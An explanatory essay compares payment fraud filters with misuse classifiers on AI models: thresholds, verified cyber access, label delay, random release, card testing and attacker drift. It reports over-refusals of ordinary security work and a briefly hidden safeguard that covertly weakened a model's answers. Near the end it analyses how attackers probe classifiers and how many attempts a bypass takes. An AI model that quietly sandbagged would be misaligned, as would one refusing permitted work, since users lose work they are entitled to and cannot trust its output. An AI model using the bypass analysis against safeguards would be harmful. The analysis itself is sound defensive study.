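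Switching to a weaker model takes less from honest users than refusing them, so a provider can justify doing it on weaker suspicion. Take the earlier case in which a harmful answer is 999 times as bad as a refusal and the threshold for blocking is a 0.1% probability of misuse. If the weaker model preserves 80% of the value for honest users and allows only 10% of the harm, the provider should switch models at about 0.02% and refuse only above 0.8%.

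Switching to a weaker model prevents little harm if that model can do almost everything the stronger one can, and it is close to a refusal if the model is much worse. The provider also has to keep reviewing which model is weak enough, and this may be why Anthropic uses an older model for cybersecurity than for biology.

If the app switches to the weaker model by mistake, that model keeps answering for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. If the user does switch back, the original request may trigger the classifier again. The classifiers also examine files, web results and stored memories, so something the user never typed may have caused the switch.

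OpenAI has tried downgrading users instead of single requests. With GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, it could move a user to a less capable model after signs of suspicious use. In the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, one member complained that false triggers were locking people out. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, released a month later, OpenAI stopped using downgrades for cybersecurity and instead blocked single messages and took action against accounts. This reduces the harm from one mistaken flag, but a series of flags can still restrict or close an account.

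### Verified access for security professionals

Anthropic and OpenAI both block fewer requests from security professionals who verify their identity. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers for the programme, starting on October 6, 2026. The table is based on the current version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Evidence | Target for a decision |
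|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID or business registration, a description of the work | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration tests, writing exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users | Also proof of expertise, such as an accreditation or a redacted test report | Two weeks, currently longer |
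| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | Also proof of authority to test such systems, reviewed with the US government | None |

In an earlier October version of the page, Anthropic gave a target of seven business days for all applications. It also said it might turn an organisation away if, for example, it could not verify what the organisation does or thought it too likely that someone could divert the model's abilities or compel access to them. The company is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Every tier prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data.

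The account also has to be secure, since anyone who steals it gains the same access. Organisations need multi-factor authentication and have to replace their programs' keys at least every seven days. The higher tiers also require background checks and controlled devices.

OpenAI launched a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 (Fortune, 2026). It now has two tiers, called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis, and Red is for authorized attacks and vulnerability research. Applicants may have to describe their organisation, its cybersecurity abilities and the work they plan to do. Individuals can normally apply only for Blue, which doesn't reduce refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, so an independent researcher has to use an older or smaller model to get fewer refusals.

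Individuals have to pass a government ID check for OpenAI's trusted cyber access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a paid plan and a physical security key whose credentials can't be copied to another device. OpenAI made the key compulsory for existing members on October 1, 2026, and members who later remove it can lose access.

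Anthropic requires participants to let it store their data so that it can look for misuse, except for organisations that already have an exemption for its strongest models. OpenAI's approvals don't include an exemption from data storage. A company that stores data can review behaviour afterwards, so it has less need to block each doubtful request immediately. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI blocked high-risk messages for unverified customers whose data it didn't keep, and relied on monitoring and later enforcement for those whose data it did. However, storage also leaves details of a security team's unfixed flaws on another company's servers.

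### Researchers' complaints and the companies' replies

Complaints about mistaken blocks began before these tiers existed. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* reports that an earlier Claude model blocked harmless requests. TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) cites Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force security team, who said when Fable 5 came out in June that the model refused anything even "tangentially cyber related", including a request to read a blog post. Another researcher said they were blocked after asking for a code review. Anthropic didn't immediately respond to TechCrunch.

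./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) is a developer's account of asking Claude Code, in November, to look for easy security improvements in his own product. It found a flaw with a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. He objected that to get permission to protect his own service, he had to hand over an identity document, wait several business days and give up any exemption from data storage. He also pointed out that criminals can use open models with the safeguards removed.

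The developer finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, according to KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026). Similarly, a card buyer may abandon a purchase when the bank asks for a code. One developer's experience cannot show how often this happens, and he didn't name the Claude model involved. But Anthropic says nobody needs its verification programme for everyday secure development, so his case looks like a false alarm by its own standard.

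Verification can also go smoothly. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, van de Meer (2026) describes a mid-session block by Opus 5.5 and a successful application the same day. A researcher who says Anthropic verified him instantly reports in the forum post *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success* that he passed OpenAI's identity check but still received a message that he was unverified or ineligible. Support staff told him they had no way to escalate the problem.

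Both companies acknowledge false alarms. Anthropic says it is working to reduce them for secure coding, and it tells blocked Opus 5.5 users that the safeguards sometimes flag work unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that legitimate research may occasionally trigger its safeguards while the company calibrates them, though the company expects this to affect only a small portion of traffic. OpenAI has also apologised for a technical error in its verification process. After correcting the error, it removed access from the affected Blue members and asked them to apply again.

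Neither company says what share of blocked security requests came from people doing legitimate work, a figure that would settle the argument. The complaints show that mistaken blocks happen, but they come from people annoyed enough to write about them, so they cannot show how common the blocks are.

### What an identity check can settle about intent

An identity check works against stolen cards because confirming that the cardholder is the one paying rules out that kind of fraud. Confirming a user's identity doesn't rule out misuse of a language model, since a criminal can have a valid passport. A request for ransomware is harmful whoever makes it, and a request for an exploit may be harmful or useful depending on what the user does next.

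Language model misuse resembles an authorized scam more than a stolen card, because in both misuse and scams the system can identify the user correctly and still allow harm. But a scam victim may change their mind after a warning or a few days' delay, while someone who intends to attack a hospital already knows the purpose of the request. Asking them to confirm good intentions only gives them an opportunity to lie, and a delay helps only if someone uses it to examine evidence.

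Identity checks still help the provider estimate p, the probability that a requester is malicious. Suppose that one in 1,000 people who ask for a certain exploit is malicious, but only one in 100,000 of those who work for verified testing firms. If the provider applies the same threshold of 0.01% to everyone, it should refuse an unknown user and answer a verified tester.

Verification also makes it easier to hold people responsible. Someone banned under their own name can't easily open another account, and an attacker who has shown a passport has more reason to fear an investigation. These effects discourage misuse, but they don't show what a particular user intends.

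Evidence about the target would be more informative. Strong customer authentication ties each proof of identity to one amount and one payee, while a verified-access tier covers many requests over a long period. Anthropic partly addresses this difference for in-house red teams by requiring them to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. For software agents that can take sensitive actions, OpenAI advises developers to compare every proposed action with the approved scope before the agent takes it.

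A provider could also ask users to prove they control a system, for example by placing a code on the website they want to test. The developer who wanted to secure his own product could have passed this check without showing a passport. The check would be less useful for source code, since anyone can copy a public program and claim to maintain it. It also wouldn't stop someone from testing an exploit on their own server and then using it on another company's.

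### What a blocked person learns

When an issuer declines a payment, it returns a short code. Under the common standard for card messages, 51 means insufficient funds, 54 means an expired card and 59 means suspected fraud. Code 05, "do not honour", gives no reason. Stripe, a payment processor, advises shops that see a decline for suspected fraud or a stolen card to present it to the customer as an ordinary decline, so that a thief doesn't learn the bank has noticed.

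Issuers use some decline codes to tell the shop how to fix a declined payment. If a shop relies on an exemption from strong customer authentication and the issuer disagrees, the issuer can return a "soft decline" to ask the shop to try again with a challenge. An honest buyer can then complete the purchase, but knowing that a challenge is required doesn't help a thief who lacks the cardholder's phone.

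Language model providers have adopted similar codes. For programs that use Claude, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists categories such as "cyber", "bio" and "frontier_llm", each with a brief explanation. A program can use the category to choose a fallback model, but the response doesn't show which words triggered the classifier or how close the request was to the threshold. OpenAI returns the error "cyber_policy" and lets customers appeal if they lose access. If a person fails its identity verification, however, OpenAI's support staff cannot explain the checks behind the result or override it.

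In June 2026, Anthropic briefly used a safeguard that deliberately weakened Fable 5's help with some work on developing advanced AI models. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's system card, but users could not see when it happened, as they could with the blocks on biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Researchers who often disagreed with each other about AI safety objected, and one former White House adviser called the policy "secret sabotage".

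Anthropic reversed the decision the day after the launch. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a spokesperson told Fortune the company had made "the wrong tradeoff". The restriction stayed in place, but flagged requests would now visibly go to Opus 4.8, and programs would receive a reason for the refusal.

In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it hid the safeguard because users can probe a visible one, which therefore has to be more robust and takes longer to build. A hidden safeguard could cover a narrower range of requests and cause very few false positives, so Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives once the safeguard became visible.

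The argument is reasonable, but it covers only the number of mistakes. A false alarm that the user can see delays them, but they can rephrase the request or use another model. If the user can't see it, they may build on a bad answer or conclude that their own idea doesn't work. A declined card payment never does this kind of damage, because the buyer knows that the payment failed. Secrecy also hides mistakes from the provider, since users are unlikely to report a block they don't know about.

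## Learning from outcomes that arrive late or never

A company learns little from blocks that users can see. When a bank declines a payment, nobody finds out whether it would have been disputed. When the bank approves a fraudulent payment, it finds out only after the cardholder notices the charge and complains. Researchers call this wait "label delay." They call the permanent lack of outcomes for blocked cases the "selective labels problem," which waiting longer does not solve.

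### Frauds that surface weeks later

Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, describe two sources of labels at companies like their employer, the travel site Booking.com. Investigators take between a few minutes and a few days to reach a verdict, while outside reports of fraud, such as those from card issuers, take days or weeks.

A company that trains its model on very recent payments will train it to treat many frauds as honest. If only half of last month's frauds have led to disputes so far, the other half look like ordinary purchases. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk about his work at the payment processor Stripe, Manapat describes leaving a 60-day gap between the newest data and the model's launch. For a model that goes live on December 31, the company trains on payments made up to September and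 tests on October's, so the newest fraud in the data is already two months old.

Investigators' verdicts can partly make up for late or missing outcomes. Tax and colleagues describe a published design with two models, one trained on these quick verdicts and the other on the slower reports. But investigators mostly look at payments that already seem suspicious, and they sometimes miss fraud.

### Blocked payments that never get an outcome

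In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls advising a company that wanted software to help decide on small loans. He could check the software's judgement when it would have refused a loan that the loan officers had made, by looking at whether the borrower repaid, but not when it would have approved a loan they had refused, because that loan was never made.

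Suppose a bank wants to loosen its filter. It blocked 20,000 payments last month, and a new model would have approved 6,000 of them. The bank can't tell from its records how many of those 6,000 were fraudulent; it could be none or all of them. D'Amour shows that this uncertainty grows in proportion to the share of cases that the old system refused and the new one would accept. A bank can therefore use its records to judge a small change fairly well, but not a complete replacement.

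Retraining makes the problem worse, because each model's blocks limit which payments the next one can learn from. Manapat describes a model that Stripe retrained after a year of blocking, with the same features and method and as much data as before. The new model did much worse in testing, and then in live use. Manapat attributes most of the decline to the first model's blocks, which had removed payments from the training data, rather than to fraudsters adapting.

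Suppose that 90% of payments made through an anonymising service are fraudulent, and a fraud model blocks nearly all of them. The few payments it approves look safe in other ways, and most of them are honest. A second model trained only on the approved payments will score the service as fairly safe and start letting the fraud through.

Wrongful blocks can also accumulate. Blevins points out in *Beware of False Positive Accumulation* that missed frauds appear in the next set of chargebacks, so each new model corrects them, while wrongful blocks never appear and go uncorrected. This seems most likely where a company adds new rules without removing old ones. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) found in a simulation of fraud screening that missing labels can also widen the differences between groups in how often the system wrongly flags them.

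### Guessing the missing outcomes

Lenders have worked on this problem for decades. They call it reject inference, which means estimating how rejected applicants would have behaved. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) could test it unusually well because a lender had approved a sample of loans at random. They found that adding guessed outcomes to the training data improved credit models only modestly. Correcting the evaluation helped more, and using the corrected estimates to decide how many loans to approve raised profit by about 8%.

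Tests on approved borrowers alone made the models look better than they were, because the previous model had considered those applicants the safest. Giving more weight to approved customers who resemble rejected ones helps only if the lender has approved such customers. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) similarly argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections often fail even when the records contain everything that influenced the decision.

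eBay has tried a newer version of the same idea. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, had about 2.06 million approved payments with known outcomes and 3.91 million blocked ones without. They trained a small model by rewarding it for good decisions, and had a language model write the formula for the rewards. For blocked payments, the formula relied mainly on the score from eBay's newest fraud model.

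Over four later months, the new model beat a version trained only on approved payments. When both caught 80% of fraud by value, its precision by value was 55.2%, compared with 50.4% for the other version. At 90% recall, it was ahead overall but behind in three of the four months. However, eBay can calculate precision only for payments with known outcomes, so the test presumably left out blocked payments. Kozodoi and colleagues warn that such tests mislead. If the newest fraud model wrongly scores a group of customers as risky, the formula also rewards blocking them, so the method could repeat old mistakes. Qu and colleagues themselves caution against treating these rewards as true labels.

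### Letting a few blocked payments through

A company can estimate how many of its blocks are wrong by randomly approving a small share of the payments it would have blocked. Suppose a bank's model would block 20,000 payments in a month, and the bank lets a random 5% of them through and waits for disputes. If 700 of those 1,000 payments turn out to be legitimate, each represents 20, so the model was wrong about roughly 14,000 of the 20,000. The margin of error is roughly 600 either way.

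The bank can also use this sample to calculate the model's recall. The 300 frauds among the released payments represent 6,000. If another 2,000 frauds scored too low to be blocked, the model identified 6,000 of 8,000, or 75%. Without the random sample, the bank would know about the 2,000 frauds it missed but not how many it had stopped.

For training, the bank gives each released payment a weight of 20 and each ordinary approved payment a weight of 1. The weighted data then resemble what the bank would have seen if it had blocked nothing. The 300 frauds among the released payments would cost €30,000 at €100 each.

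Manapat describes Stripe's version as more selective. A payment that scores 100 is almost certainly fraudulent, so releasing it costs money and teaches little, while one just above the threshold could easily be honest. Stripe therefore releases payments less often as their scores rise, and weights each one accordingly:

weight = 1 / probability of release

A payment with a 20% chance of release counts as five payments. Manapat illustrates the method with four payments whose outcomes are known. An honest payment that scored 10 and a fraud that scored 45 were below the blocking threshold of 50, and each has a weight of 1. The other two were released at random. One was an honest payment that scored between 50 and 62 and has a weight of 4, and the other was a fraud that scored 65 and has a weight of 5. Stripe can use the same records to compare thresholds, including more lenient ones.

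| Block scores above | Weight blocked | Weight of fraud blocked | Precision | Recall |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 40 | 10 | 6 | 60% | 100% |
| 50 | 9 | 5 | 56% | 83% |
| 62 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 83% |

Four payments prove nothing, but with millions the same arithmetic lets Stripe test any number of candidate models without putting each one into service.

Large weights make the estimates unstable. If Stripe releases one in 10,000 of the highest-scoring payments, each released payment has a weight of 10,000, and Manapat shows the company's estimates jumping as such payments entered and left a 90-day window. Retries are also a problem, because a thief may try the same card ten times and those attempts are not independent. Manapat's solution is to release or block the whole checkout session.

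Adyen, another payment processor, settles a very small random share of payments whatever their risk result, and calls these payments "control traffic". Adyen's *Control traffic* describes the practice as an industry standard that excludes payments of €2,000 or more, payments from high-risk countries and payments refused several times in a row. These exclusions limit losses, but they also mean that Adyen can't use control traffic to check whether its blocks on large payments are right. Adyen's *Why was a payment allowed by Control Traffic?* warns shops that the practice will occasionally let a fraud through.

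Complaints are easier to collect, but they are poor evidence. A white paper from Sift, which sells fraud software, quotes a practitioner who says that counting complaints and repeat attempts always underestimates false declines, because many wrongly declined customers neither complain nor try again. His team also approved a random sample of transactions it would otherwise have declined.

### Coinbase's weekly rules

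Random release does not shorten the wait for outcomes. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) describes a test at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, of a system designed to work despite that wait. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads each payment alongside up to 15 of the customer's recent ones and rates the new payment's risk from 1 to 5. The system blocks payments rated 4 or 5. It also keeps a short list of rules that can change only borderline decisions, by blocking some payments rated 3 or releasing some rated 4.

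Once a week, a language model studies the mistakes discovered so far and suggests conditions for new rules, such as ranges of payment amounts. Ordinary software combines these conditions into candidate rules and tests them on past payments. To enter the list, a blocking rule must have caught at least two additional frauds, with supporting evidence from at least two weeks. Its precision must also be at least 15% higher than the reviewer's, even at the low end of the margin of error. Over the whole test, the software made 9,789 checks, admitted eight rules and later removed two.

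The sample contained 16,140 payments over nine weeks, including 813 frauds. Tan and colleagues kept every known fraud but only some of the legitimate payments, so the 5% fraud rate is artificially high. To imitate label delay, they based each week's rules only on outcomes from at least two weeks earlier. They compared the rules with CatBoost, a standard model made of decision trees, trained either once or again every month. The table gives percentage-point differences from the CatBoost version trained once.

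| System | Payments blocked | Precision | Recall | Share of fraud value caught | Average time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CatBoost, trained once | 5.00% | – | – | – | under 0.1 s |
| CatBoost, retrained monthly | 5.00% | +4.2 | +4.1 | +3.9 | under 0.1 s |
| Language model without rules | 5.97% | −0.9 | +5.0 | −7.6 | 1.44 s |
| SR-Fraud | 6.08% | +4.5 | +12.3 | +11.7 | 1.45 s |

SR-Fraud caught more fraud partly because it blocked more payments. When Tan and colleagues let each CatBoost version block as many payments as SR-Fraud, SR-Fraud's recall was 8.2 points higher than that of the version trained once, but only 3.7 points higher than that of the version retrained monthly. The second difference could be chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −2.8 to 10.4. The study therefore shows an advantage only over the version trained once.

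The rules raised the share of fraud value that the language model caught by 19.3 points, with almost no extra blocks. Most of that gain came from rules the system had built from older data before the test began. The weekly updates added only 4.3 points to the share of fraud value caught and 0.5 points to recall. The checks also mattered. When the language model instead wrote itself free-text advice each week, with no checks, it blocked 14.8% of payments.

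In week eight, fraudsters made 206 small payments in a coordinated attack. SR-Fraud caught 41.7 percentage points more of them than CatBoost trained once, while monthly retraining caught only 9.2 points more. When SR-Fraud and the version trained once blocked the same number of payments, SR-Fraud still led by 34.5 points. The weekly rules cannot have learned from this attack, because its outcomes arrived after the test had ended. Even without rules, the language model was 38.4 points ahead, apparently because a burst of payments looks odd beside a customer's recent history. The language model was therefore the best defence against a new attack under label delay, because it could recognise the attack without any labels.

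The reviewer takes 1.45 seconds, far too long for a limit like Ant International's 250 milliseconds. Tan and colleagues intend it only for ambiguous cases, as the second stage of a cascade.

SR-Fraud also faces selective labels, because the outcomes of payments it blocks are never observed. To decide which payments rated 4 to release, it uses the outcomes of similar payments that it rated 3 and approved. The researchers could test this substitute because every payment in the sample had gone through. Using the true outcomes would have raised recall by another 2.7 points. But Coinbase's earlier checks had approved all of these payments, so the study cannot show how SR-Fraud would handle payments that those checks blocked.

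### Guardrails without chargebacks

A language model provider lacks even the late labels. If someone uses an answer to write malware or plan a poisoning, the harm happens elsewhere, and the victim usually cannot know that a model was involved.

| What the filter did | What a bank learns | What a model provider learns |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed a bad case | A chargeback, often weeks later | Usually nothing |
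| Allowed a good case | No dispute arrives | Usually nothing |
| Blocked a bad case | Nothing | Nothing about what the user would have done |
| Blocked a good case | Perhaps a complaint or a retry | Perhaps a complaint or a rephrased prompt |

There are also hardly any past cases of people using language models to make weapons. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) acknowledges that the company cannot base an estimate of this risk on "solid real-world statistics". The company expects that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make such a weapon, so any visible harm would come long after the conversation.

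Providers have one advantage over banks because the text itself often shows misuse. A provider that stores conversations can read them, including the ones it blocked, and label those that broke its rules without waiting for harm. These labels are proxies for the truth, and each method of producing them leaves something out.

The quickest way to get labelled examples is to generate them from written rules, as Anthropic does to train its classifiers, because the provider then knows each label in advance. A filter's score on these examples shows whether it recognises the kinds of misuse the rules describe, but not how often real users attempt them or whether the filter would recognise misuse that the rule writers did not anticipate.

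A model can instead grade real conversations. Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers on stored traffic than on live traffic, since grading stored traffic has no deadline. But when misuse is rare, small grading errors can greatly inflate the count. If 100 of a million exchanges are harmful, a grader that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will flag about 1,090 exchanges, nearly 11 times the number that are harmful. OpenAI's estimate that 0.05% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's answers break its harassment rules has the same problem. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 2,000 would produce that figure even if there were no violations. A grader that learned from the same rules as the filter may also miss the same misuse.

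Human reviewers can correct some of a grader's mistakes and examine a random sample of what it passed. But they are slow, and like a classifier, they cannot tell a user's intentions from the text.

In red-teaming, people attack the system on purpose, so the provider knows that every attempt is an attack. In a public challenge, Anthropic asked participants to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight, after an average of about 50 hours. This measures how much effort an attack takes, but not how many people are attempting one. Anthropic later deployed different classifiers, which were smaller and had a lower target for false positives. The company acknowledges that these might be easier to beat, and that a real attacker's questions might be easier to get answered than the eight in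 the test.

User appeals reveal some false refusals, but they undercount them for the same reason that complaints undercount false declines. Some appeals come from people whom the filter blocked correctly, and appeals don't reveal misuse that the filter missed. A shadow deployment, like Anthropic's month-long test of its probe, measures how much real traffic a filter would block, but not how many of those blocks would be correct.

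In misuse filtering, the closest equivalent to a chargeback is evidence from outside the provider. Anthropic pays contractors to watch forums and black markets for working jailbreaks and stolen access keys. A jailbreak on sale is strong evidence of a gap in the filter, but failing to find one proves little, because a careful attacker wouldn't advertise.

### Random release for language models

A provider could copy the payment companies by answering a random share of the requests it would have blocked. This is reasonable for some categories. If the filter flags 20,000 requests as possible marketing spam and the provider answers 5% of them, the worst result is more junk mail. The provider may also learn whether the requests were for spam, because recipients can complain about the account and its later requests may show what the user was doing.

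The release should apply to a whole account for a fixed period. If each request had its own 5% chance of release, someone who sent the same prompt 14 times would probably get an answer. Stripe released whole sessions for the same reason.

For weapons, both the cost and the benefit of releasing flagged requests are different. In the earlier example, the filter flagged 5,000 exchanges, ten of them harmful. Releasing 5% would mean answering 250 requests, of which 0.5 would be harmful on average. If each harmful answer has an expected cost of $1 million, the experiment has an expected cost of $500,000. At $100 million per harmful answer, that rises to $50 million. The average also doesn't show the worst case, in which one released answer contributes to a mass killing. Payment companies avoid large losses by capping the payment amount, as Adyen does at €2,000, but nobody can limit the damage from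 a pathogen this way.

The provider would also learn almost nothing from releasing the 250 answers, because no one would later report whether they were misused. Random release works for cards because a later dispute, or the lack of one, shows whether each payment was fraudulent.

Model providers can run a safer experiment that banks cannot. The provider can let the model finish a blocked answer on its own servers, show it to nobody outside and have experts grade it. The grades would show how many blocked answers contained nothing dangerous, but not what the users wanted them for. A bank cannot test a blocked payment this way because completing the payment sends the money.

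Anthropic lets some vetted organisations use its models without the live classifiers. If, with their consent, it ran the classifiers on their traffic without blocking anything, most flags would probably be false alarms, and reviewers could see which kinds of legitimate work trigger them. But these customers, like a lender's approved borrowers, are not a random sample. The data would still omit students and independent researchers whom the filter wrongly blocks.

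## Opponents who test the filter and change their methods

A filter becomes less accurate as people's behaviour changes, even if its training labels were complete and accurate, because those labels describe past behaviour. Engineers call this drift, a term that covers changes that have different causes and need different remedies.

In December, honest customers buy from unfamiliar shops, spend more and send parcels to new addresses. A fraud model trained on summer purchases will wrongly decline more of their payments, even though fraudsters haven't changed their methods. Retraining on more recent data fixes much of this, because these customers aren't trying to mislead the bank.

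Fraudsters probe a filter to find out what it lets through. If a bank declines purchases above €200 from a new device, a fraudster who tries €250, then €220, then €190 has a good idea of the limit after three attempts. Once fraudsters stay below the limit, the bank's recall falls, even if the number of attempted frauds stays the same. Retraining the model helps only until fraudsters have probed the new version.

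Fraudsters may also stop trying to get past one bank's filter and move to another bank or another kind of payment. The first bank's fraud rate then falls while losses rise elsewhere. If the bank looks only at its own fraud rate, it could wrongly conclude that its model has improved.

### Card testing

In card testing, criminals try stolen or guessed card details in bulk to see which ones work. Visa's *Anti-Enumeration and Account Testing Best Practices for Merchants* (2023) describes two forms. In an enumeration attack, software repeatedly submits payments with different card numbers, expiry dates, security codes or postcodes until a combination succeeds. In account testing, the criminal makes one or two small purchases, often for less than $10, to check that an account is active. The criminal can then use or sell the working cards.

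The criminal wants the issuer's reply, and the purchase itself hardly matters. Even a decline is useful if it reveals which detail was wrong. Suppose a criminal has a valid card number but doesn't know the expiry date, which could be any of 60 months, or the three-digit security code. There are 60 × 1,000 = 60,000 combinations, and a criminal who learns only "approved" or "declined" may have to try them all. If each decline shows which of the two details is wrong, 60 attempts are enough to find the date and 1,000 more to find the code.

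Less informative replies would therefore greatly slow card testers, but honest shops need to know why a payment failed. TabaPay's *Transaction Integrity*, a guide from a payment processor, sorts decline codes by whether the shop should try again. It tells issuers to make minimal use of the remaining codes, which give shops little useful information. Hiding the reason from the buyer, as Stripe advises for suspected fraud, doesn't work if the criminal controls the merchant account. Visa warns that some card testers open merchant accounts under false identities or take over real ones.

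Another defence is to limit repeated attempts. Visa charges a fee from the sixteenth time a shop retries a declined payment within 30 days, according to Nets' *Visa Fines on attempts to complete already declined transactions*. The limit varies, and TabaPay lists 20 retries for some decline codes. Mastercard has a similar charge of $0.74 for every 10 unsuccessful attempts on one card within 24 hours, according to TD's *Excessive Transaction Attempts*. These fees give shops and their banks a reason to stop card testing, though the thief doesn't pay them.

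Card networks had other aims for these limits besides stopping criminals. In a 2020 bulletin, Visa said it would allow up to 15 retries partly to raise approval rates, since a payment that fails for lack of funds may succeed after payday.

A limit on each card does little against someone who has many cards. Fifteen guesses have a 1.5% chance of finding a three-digit code, so a criminal with the numbers and expiry dates of 10,000 cards could make 15 guesses on each and expect to find about 150 codes without exceeding the limit on any card. Visa therefore recommends that shops also count attempts by device, internet address, email address and session. It also suggests adding random pauses, which barely affect a shopper but slow down software that needs thousands of replies.

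Visa (2025) also makes acquirers responsible for keeping their merchants below set levels of card testing. The thresholds are 300,000 suspected test payments and 20% of the merchant's authorization attempts.

### Visa's attack score

A shop sees only the attempts on its own site, so a criminal who spreads attempts over hundreds of shops may not stand out at any of them. Visa analyses every online or other remote payment on its network, identifies the merchants and ranges of card numbers under attack, and issues alerts. In 2024 it added the 20-millisecond score mentioned earlier, a two-digit estimate of how likely a payment is to be part of an enumeration attack, which issuers can use in their own rules. Visa trained the model on more than 15 billion transactions and reports that the model's false positive rate is 85% lower than that of "other risk models", which it doesn't name (Visa, 2024).

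It is less clear how quickly criminals use the cards they find. In its 2024 announcement, Visa reports that 33% of enumerated accounts suffered fraud within five days. In its fact sheet, the 33% refers only to the enumerated accounts that suffered fraud at all. This is a much weaker claim because it leaves open how many enumerated accounts criminals ever use.

The best evidence that these defences work comes from the first half of 2026, when card testing rose 35% from a year earlier but fraud losses on the tested cards fell 21.4%, according to Visa (2026). The loss per attempt therefore fell by about 42% (0.786 / 1.35 = 0.58). Visa credits its operations centre, which blocked three times as many test payments as in the previous six months.

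Losses per attempt may also have fallen partly because software makes attempts cheaper, which leads criminals to make more attempts that have little chance of success. An earlier report by Visa (2025) fits this explanation. Over six months, test payments rose by 22% but the number of different cards rose by only 8%, so criminals made about 13% more attempts per card. But cheaper attempts would not by themselves reduce total losses, which also fell in 2026.

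### Fraud that moves elsewhere

Chip cards are the best-known example of a defence that moved fraud instead of ending it. A magnetic stripe holds the same data for every purchase, so a criminal who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip produces a new code for each payment, which makes copied data nearly useless in a shop. But a customer who types a card number into a website doesn't use the chip. As countries adopted chip cards, counterfeit fraud in shops fell and criminals turned to online payments.

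This shift is called displacement, and the simplest measure of it is a ratio:

displacement = increase in fraud elsewhere caused by the control / fraud that the control prevented

If a new control prevents €10 million of fraud in shops but causes €7 million more online, displacement is 70% and the net saving is €3 million. It is hard to measure how much of an increase in online fraud the control caused. For example, online shopping was growing while banks introduced chip cards, so some of the additional online fraud would have happened anyway.

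Visa believes a similar shift is happening now, from attacks on the card system to scams that deceive people into paying. According to Visa's *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026), losses from enumeration were 16% lower in the second half of 2025 than a year earlier, and fraud with device tokens, the substitute card numbers that phones store, was 9.6% lower. Visa identified nearly $1 billion in attempted scams in the same six months. The New Statesman (Ghana)'s *AI automates attacks against third-party payment providers* (2026) reports that Visa identified more than $1.4 billion in the next six months, while fraud incidents involving outside companies that serve several banks or shops rose by 62%.

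These figures fit Visa's explanation but don't prove it. The scam total depends on how hard Visa's investigators look, and it counts attempts rather than losses. New criminals may also be running the scams. Michael Jabbara (2026), who heads payment risk at Visa, points out that AI has made fraud possible for people without technical skill, which would increase scams even if no card testers switched to them.

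Visa nevertheless sensibly concludes that banks should track where fraud is moving as well as how much they lose. A bank that credits its new filter with the entire drop in card fraud may miss a rise in fraudulent transfers from the same customers' accounts.

### How many attempts it takes to get past a guardrail

The same kinds of drift affect guardrails. Honest users make new requests as models improve, attackers vary their prompts to find what a classifier misses, and some people whose requests are blocked try a different model.

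Attacks on Anthropic's probe-based system provide a rough measure of how well a guardrail resists probing. Cunningham and colleagues counted one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, or 0.005 per thousand. If each attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Setting this to one half and solving for n gives, for small p:

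n = ln 2 / p = 0.693 × 198,000 ≈ 137,000

So 137,000 attempts would have an even chance of producing one serious bypass, and a million attempts would have a chance of about 99%.

The estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single success. If events occur at a steady rate and one is observed, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number is about 0.025 to 5.6. An even chance of success could therefore take anywhere from 25,000 to 5.4 million attempts.

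The assumption that attempts are independent is also wrong. The participants made an average of about 114 attempts an hour, so 137,000 attempts would take about 1,200 hours. The person who found the vulnerability needed 30 hours, or about 3,400 attempts at the average rate. This could be luck, but attackers also learn from each failure, like the fraudster who finds a bank's €200 limit in three payments. So one person who makes 137,000 attempts is probably more dangerous than a thousand people who each give up after 137.

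Attackers also differ in skill, which an average success rate doesn't show. Suppose that 99 out of 100 attackers have no chance of success and that everyone makes the same number of attempts. If the average is one success in 198,000 attempts, the remaining attacker's rate must be one in 1,980. That attacker has an even chance of succeeding within about 1,370 attempts, a hundredth of the number calculated from the group average. Attackers who share what they learn can make progress even faster.

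### One bypass, many uses

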